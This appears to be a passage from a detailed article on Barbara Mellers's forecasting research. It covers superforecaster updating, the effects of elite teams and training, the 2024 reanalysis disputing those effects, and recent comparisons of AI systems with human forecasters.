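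Mellers and colleagues measured motivation by how many questions people attempted and how often they updated their forecasts. Superforecasters did more of both. They also scored higher on competitiveness and the desire to be the best, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. But updating is an imperfect measure of motivation because it also affects the score directly. The link between updating and accuracy disappeared when Mellers and her colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast on a question, and grew stronger when they looked only at last forecasts. Frequent updaters were more accurate largely because they used newer information.

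In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), including Mellers and Tetlock, examined updating more closely. They used more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions from all four years, made by people who worked without seeing one another's predictions. They measured how often people changed their forecasts, how large the changes were, and how often people re-entered the same number. For example, someone who goes from 25% to 45% and then to 9% has made changes of 20 and 36 percentage points, an average of 28.

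The most accurate forecasters made small, frequent changes to their forecasts, while the least accurate tended to re-enter their original forecasts or make occasional large revisions. This was not obvious in advance, because laboratory studies had often found that people change their minds too little when they see new evidence, which would suggest that larger updates are better.

The frequency and size of updates indicated different strengths. People who updated often were more knowledgeable and open-minded, looked at more information, and improved over time. Those who made small updates had higher fluid intelligence, and their advantage in accuracy came from their initial forecasts. A small update can therefore be a sign of a good first estimate, and someone who starts with a poor estimate may need to make a large update. Training also seems to have improved accuracy partly by making updates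 smaller. Organisations can use these patterns to help identify good forecasters before enough questions have closed to score them.

### The effect of elite teams

Superforecasters always worked in teams. Mellers and colleagues report that members of these teams shared more information than members of regular teams, held more discussions, encouraged one another more, and spent more effort reviewing their successes and failures. This makes it hard to interpret the best-known evidence for superforecasters' skill, which is that they did not regress to the mean.

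Regression to the mean happens whenever luck contributes to a score. Kokotajlo, citing *Superforecasting*, gives a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next. With that correlation, people who are two standard deviations better than average one year should average only 1.3 standard deviations better the next. But *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* reports that the superforecasters defied this expectation two years in a row.

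Mellers and her co-authors took the superforecasters' sustained accuracy as evidence of skill. But tournament scores always reflect some luck, so a group chosen for high scores should fall back somewhat even if its members are very skilled. If it doesn't, something has probably made them better. All of these forecasters had just joined elite teams, which could have improved their forecasting enough to offset the expected fall.

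About 70% of superforecasters kept their status the following year, according to the same book, despite some regression to the mean. If scores followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.65 between years, only about 27% of one year's top 2% would be in the next year's top 2%. The calculation is rough, partly because the project selected people within groups, but the large gap also suggests that the elite teams helped their members remain among the top forecasters.

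Horowitz and colleagues found a better way to separate the two effects. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Someone who narrowly qualified for an elite team should be about as skilled as someone who narrowly missed, so a sudden difference between them the next year is probably due to the invitation. In its basic form, the model is

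Year 2 accuracy = *a* + *b* × (Year 1 score) + *c* × (invited to an elite team),

where *c* is the size of the jump at the cut-off. The researchers included people who had answered at least 45 questions in Year 1 and 30 in Year 2.

They estimated the jump at 0.265 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.035. Among the 743 forecasters in the 2015 study, average standardised scores had a standard deviation of 0.29, so the effect of an invitation was nearly as large as the gap between an average forecaster and one at about the 80th percentile. Because the estimate includes people who declined, the effect of joining was probably larger. The result held when the researchers controlled for other measures of accuracy in Year 1 and for the number of questions people answered.

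This is strong evidence that the project partly "created" its superforecasters, but it doesn't show that teamwork alone was responsible. Everyone in the elite teams also received probability training, while only some of the people who narrowly missed selection did, and those people were split between ordinary teams and working alone. Horowitz and his colleagues reply that training can't by itself explain the elite teams' results, because other trained teams did worse. But training could still explain part of the jump, as could the honour of being chosen. The checks they describe also don't adjust for how often people updated their forecasts, which matters because elite team members updated far more than others.

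The design provides little evidence about the very best forecasters, who were well above the cut-off and may have gained more or less from their teammates than those near it. It also does not show why the teams helped. Members may have had more information or analysed it better together. The researchers also used software to sort the forecasters' written explanations by topic. Teams that cooperated more and reasoned more explicitly about probability tended to be more accurate, but these correlations do not establish that either behaviour improved accuracy.

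Choosing forecasters with good records also helped. Atanasov and colleagues found that small crowds of superforecasters were more accurate than larger crowds of less select forecasters, both in team polls and in prediction markets. But the superforecasters could have brought habits from their elite teams, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the talent they started with.

### Other kinds of judgment

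In 2017 Mellers and her colleagues tested whether superforecasters were also better at tasks unrelated to world events. They distinguished four standards of good judgment. Correspondence means agreement with the facts, which a Brier score measures. Coherence means following the rules of logic and probability. Consistency means judging similar cases alike, and discrimination means judging different cases differently.

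They ran two online surveys six months apart. The first had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and the second had 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates. The regular forecasters had worked alone, without training.

To measure consistency and discrimination, the researchers asked people what probability they attached to phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely" in statements about possible events. Participants gave their best estimate and the lowest and highest plausible values. Superforecasters generally gave narrower ranges. In the first survey, their range for "almost impossible" averaged 17 percentage points, compared with 26 for regular forecasters and 30 for undergraduates. Their estimates for "almost impossible" and "almost certain" were also further apart. But their reading of a phrase varied with the event about as much as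 everyone else's did, so they were no more consistent on that measure.

The first survey tested coherence by asking people to choose useful evidence. In one task, they had to decide which of two teams had sent a coded message, and could look at two of four sets of records. A useful pair let them compare how often both teams used the same code or the same radio frequency. Superforecasters chose a useful pair 41% of the time, regular forecasters 36% and undergraduates 32%, where guessing would give 33%. These differences were not statistically significant. In a medical problem, 77% of superforecasters picked the more informative of two tests, compared with 63% of regular forecasters and 54% of undergraduates.

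The second survey used five problems that call for Bayes' theorem, much like the cab problem that Mellers had studied with Birnbaum. The last three columns show the percentage of each group who came within one percentage point of the right answer:

| Problem | Right answer | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked engine part | 47% | 46 | 19 | 6 |
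| Die and two urns | 29% | 34 | 13 | 5 |
| Breast cancer screening | 8% | 40 | 18 | 11 |
| Two cookie jars | 60% | 55 | 28 | 28 |
| HIV test | 20% | 78 | 49 | 44 |

Superforecasters did better on every problem, though most of them still got three of the five wrong. Those who missed the right answer were generally about as far off as people in the other groups. Kokotajlo quotes Mellers as saying, when asked at a seminar whether superforecasters fall for the usual biases, "The answer is sort of, some of them do, but not as many."

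Superforecasters had taken a course that covered base rates, and the regular forecasters in the study had not. Training and intelligence could each explain some of the difference on the Bayesian problems, so the comparison doesn't show that skill at forecasting carries over to these tasks.

Mellers and her colleagues suggest that good judgment may be more of a single ability than psychologists had thought. Each person's combined score correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. Correcting for measurement error raised these correlations to 0.73 and 0.84 (the paper's discussion gives the second as 0.82), but the size of the correction implies that the combined scores had reliabilities of only about 0.4 and 0.5. Superforecasters did well on many of the tasks, but the average correlation between the separate measures was only 0.20, so someone who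 did well on one was only slightly more likely to do well on another.

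## Later tournaments and the dispute over the 2014 findings, 2016 to 2026

When the ACE tournament ended in 2015, Mellers became chief science officer of Good Judgment Inc., a post she held until 2016. She lists two later IARPA grants with Tetlock. The first was for testing and evaluation in CREATE (2016–17), a program on crowdsourcing, evidence and argument. The second was for a project called "Good Judgment 2.0" in the FOCUS program (2019–22). Since 2023 she has been on the advisory board of the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares human and AI forecasters.

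She also studied how forecasting affects the people who do it. In 2019 she, Tetlock and Hal Arkes published a study of a two-year tournament on US domestic events. According to a summary by Good Judgment, active forecasters had less polarized policy preferences than people who did not forecast, and described both their own politics and the other side's as more moderate. Putting a number on a political claim might well have this effect. But participants chose how active to be, and moderates may have been more willing to keep forecasting, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment in which everyone stayed to the end.

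### Where the gains came from

Mellers and her colleagues had designed the Good Judgment Project's training mainly to correct biases such as overconfidence and neglect of base rates. In 2021 she, Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov and Tetlock published a statistical model that could be used to check whether the training had worked by reducing bias. The bias-information-noise (BIN) model separates three reasons why one group's forecasts are better than another's. Bias is a consistent lean in one direction, information is variation related to the outcome, and noise is variation unrelated to it. The model treats an event as the result of many signals, and forecasters differ in how carefully they sample these signals and how clearly they perceive them.

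Bias and noise can worsen a Brier score equally. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a biased forecaster who always says 90% can expect the same score as a noisy one who says 50% on some days and 90% on others for no good reason. But averaging several people's forecasts can cancel out noise, though not a bias they share. Two noisy forecasters who happen to say 50% and 90% average 70%, which is correct, while any number of forecasters with the same bias still average 90%.

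The researchers compared trained with untrained forecasters, team members with people working alone, and superforecasters with members of regular teams. They expected training to reduce bias, teams to guard against groupthink and failures to share information, and elite teams to improve on all three counts. Mellers and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they were surprised to find that more than half the gain from each intervention came from less noise, so the course in avoiding biases seems to have helped people largely by making their forecasts less erratic.

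A later study with the BIN model found that simple averaging improves on a typical individual forecaster almost entirely by reducing noise. Training also reduces noise, so it should help less in an organisation that already averages many people's forecasts.

### The 2024 reanalysis

The BIN model divides a group's advantage into parts. Hauenstein and colleagues doubted that the advantage reflected ability. They reanalysed the tournament's first two years in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2024), which appeared in *Psychological Science*, the journal that had published the 2014 paper. They argued that the volunteers' freedom to choose which questions to answer, and when, affected their scores. Psychologists use the term "method variance" for differences that come from how people take part rather than from their ability.

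The 2014 paper's own figures show how much timing can matter. In Year 2, untrained people working alone averaged 0.46 on forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.26 on forecasts made in its last. Imagine two groups with exactly this accuracy at each stage. The early group makes half its forecasts in the first week and half in the last, and the late group makes a quarter in the first week and three quarters in the last. Their average scores are

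early group: 0.50 × 0.46 + 0.50 × 0.26 = 0.36

late group: 0.25 × 0.46 + 0.75 × 0.26 = 0.31.

The late group is ahead by 0.05 without being any more skilful. In Year 2, trained individuals led untrained ones by only 0.02 to 0.04 at the same stage of a question. A course that encourages people to keep checking the news could produce the same pattern without anyone gaming the tournament.

The 2014 paper's statistical controls only partly address this. They account for when each person first forecast and how often, but not for when the later forecasts came, and they treat timing as a simple addition to the score.

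Hauenstein and colleagues instead used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest form, a person of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*)).

Someone with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. Two students with the same marks on different exams can therefore receive different ability estimates. Mellers and her co-authors had used this method in *An IRT forecasting model* (2017) to fix a weakness of ordinary scoring, which gives a forecast the same credit whether a game is between a league's best and worst teams or between two equal ones.

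The 2024 model has to handle probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. It estimates a latent ability, meaning a skill that nobody observes directly, and separate tendencies in how people choose questions and when they answer. A rough version of the idea is

difference in score = difference in ability + effect of question choice + effect of timing.

Suppose trained forecasters score 0.03 better than untrained ones and choose similar questions. If forecasting later improves their scores by 0.01, the estimated effect of training on ability is the remaining 0.02. If it improves their scores by 0.03, the estimated effect is zero. If it improves them by 0.05, the estimated effect is −0.02, because trained forecasters did less well than expected from their timing alone.

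All three patterns appeared in the real data. In both years, the best-fitting models included at least one of these extra variables, and including them reduced, largely eliminated, or in some cases reversed the effects of training and teams on ability. Superforecasters also tended to participate differently from everyone else, which fits the project's own finding that they updated far more often than members of regular teams. This difference makes it hard to say what explains their accuracy.

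### How far the objection reaches

Because forecasters were assigned to groups at random, a difference in the groups' later scores is still good evidence that training and teams had an effect, even after the reanalysis. The reanalysis does raise doubts about how they worked. Training may have improved people's scores by leading them to update their forecasts, without making them better at judging the evidence available on a given day.

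Adjusting for something that training itself changes can also bias the comparison. Suppose conscientious people answer late whether or not they take the course, and the course persuades some careless people to answer late too. Among late answerers, the untrained are then all conscientious, while the trained are a mixture, so training will look worse than it is and could even look harmful. The reversed effects may have arisen this way, so they are better evidence that the original gains were partly due to timing than that training does harm.

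Timing also casts more doubt on the training result than on the team result. At each of the three stages the 2014 paper reported for Year 2, untrained teams beat untrained individuals by 0.07 to 0.10. Timing can't explain much of that lead, since the groups were forecasting at about the same point in a question's life. Question choice might explain some of it, because these are raw averages. The leads from training were smaller and less consistent.

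The project's victory is a separate matter, because under IARPA's daily scoring it could not have won by waiting until the last week.

### Mellers's reply and the proposed test

In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers argues that choice and timing are skills that accurate forecasters must have, "not bugs but features", rather than distortions to remove. She also says Hauenstein and colleagues claimed that training and teams had harmed forecasting ability. In their abstract, they made the weaker claim that reversals occurred only in some cases.

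Her case is stronger for timing than for choice. Revising an estimate when the facts change is part of a forecaster's job, but an agency that needs warning in January gains little from a forecaster who is right only in April. In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues argue that research on superforecasters has concentrated on accuracy without fully accounting for time, and they use a time-weighted Brier score. Satopää, who built many of the project's algorithms, co-wrote the paper. A score that gave more credit for being right early would let forecasters control their timing without rewarding delay.

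Choosing questions well is useful to people who can decide what to forecast, but not to an analyst whose superior sets the questions. Well before the dispute, Mellers held that this choice mattered, and in 2017 she co-wrote a paper subtitled "The questions we choose matter". But experiments with novices give this view little support. In *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience*, Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021) gave 270 people menus of 3 to 25 questions and had each of them forecast three. Those with only three on the menu, and therefore no choice, said they knew less about their topics than people with ten or more, but they were no less accurate.

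In a companion experiment with 307 people, everyone received the three questions they had ranked highest, but half believed that the selection was random. This belief made no difference to accuracy either. The participants were beginners who forecast once, without updating, and superforecasters may know better which questions suit them. The study with menus could also reliably detect only effects of medium size or larger.

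Newer trials of training have not settled the central disagreement. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a randomized experiment in a project that combined human and machine forecasts. Some participants took a course of about 30 minutes, and others read popular articles about forecasting that gave no advice on accuracy. Trained forecasters did better by 0.56 standard deviations, a larger effect than many short courses have. An animated version of the course produced more accurate forecasts than a static one. It also led people to attempt about 5% more questions and make slightly more forecasts on each, so better scores again came with changes in how people took part.

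Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result from the original tournament data. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, they used a language model to score forecasters' written explanations for 60 patterns of reasoning. Training changed how people reasoned, but its effect on accuracy was not statistically significant among forecasters new to a season (214 trained, 199 untrained). A comparison of groups this size can easily miss a small benefit, since a simple difference in averages would have to reach about 0.2 standard deviations to be significant.

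Mellers proposed to settle the dispute through an adversarial collaboration with Hauenstein and colleagues, the method she had used as arbiter between Kahneman and Hertwig in 2001. In a new tournament, everyone would forecast every event within the same period, and the researchers would vary only training and teamwork. If trained people and team members still did better, neither the choice of questions nor the timing of answers could be the reason.

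A negative result would be harder to interpret because the design removes the two skills that Mellers says good forecasters need. She could accept that training and teams don't help under fixed conditions and still argue that they help in an ordinary tournament. The researchers could test that claim too by adding groups who were free to choose their questions and times, and see how much of any advantage depended on that freedom.

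No results of the test are public as of early December 2026. The Mack Institute, part of the Wharton School, lists the test as a funded proposal under the title *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*. Mellers's CV records a 2025 grant from the institute for a study of whether brief probability training improves accuracy. It also lists a 2026 working paper, "An adversarial collaboration without the adversary", written with Tetlock and five others. Neither the paper's text nor its findings are public, and it is not known whether it reports this test.

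Good Judgment Inc.'s *Not So Fast* (2026) still cites the project's experiments as the strongest randomized evidence the company knows of that teams outperform individuals, and does not mention the reanalysis. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in whether teams outperform individuals.

### Forecasting with algorithms

Mellers set out her view of algorithms in the 2023 article with John McCoy, Louise Lu and Tetlock. It starts with the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 gathered studies comparing expert judgment with statistical formulas and found that the formulas nearly always did at least as well. Mellers and her co-authors accept this for subjects such as medicine, where a model can learn from thousands of similar patients. World politics offers far fewer comparable cases. An analyst who wants to know how the Syrian civil war will affect Syria's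 neighbours has only one such war to observe, and earlier civil wars differ from it in important ways.

They therefore recommend hybrid forecasting, which combines people and algorithms. They expect it to be more accurate than people alone, and it leaves people in charge, as they think it should. One hybrid system let forecasters see and respond to a statistical prediction on questions such as the price of petrol in Nairobi. It then weighted the human and machine forecasts by their past accuracy and by how similar they were, and it beat people working without it. Another, for clinical trials of vaccines and treatments, beat the statistical model alone. To justify combining the two, a hybrid must beat both, and of the forecasting examples in the article, only a study of six US presidential elections reports a combined forecast that beat every source that went into it.

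By 2026, AI systems had largely caught up with the best human forecasters. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its benchmark. The human forecasts dated from 2024, and Good Judgment objected that those superforecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated. A comparison with current forecasters was just as close. On 1 December, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus had beaten a team of the ten best bots by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. These results undercut the 2023 article's premise that world events are especially unsuited to algorithms, since language models can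 read the news and don't need thousands of similar cases. They are weaker evidence about hybrids, because neither test measured whether adding people improves on the machines alone. Some of the machines were also already using human judgment, since they could see the market price on ForecastBench questions taken from prediction platforms. An August analysis, *The copier line*, found that none of them reliably beat that price.

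Mellers's own projects with language models began with a 2024 grant to study how the wording of instructions affects the models' forecasts. Two grants in 2025 were for using AI to resolve scientific disputes and conduct adversarial collaborations. A 2026 paper, still under review, applies this approach to a debate about how readily people notice members of minorities. Its title says AI "assists" the collaboration. The paper has 18 authors, including Mellers, Tetlock and Satopää.
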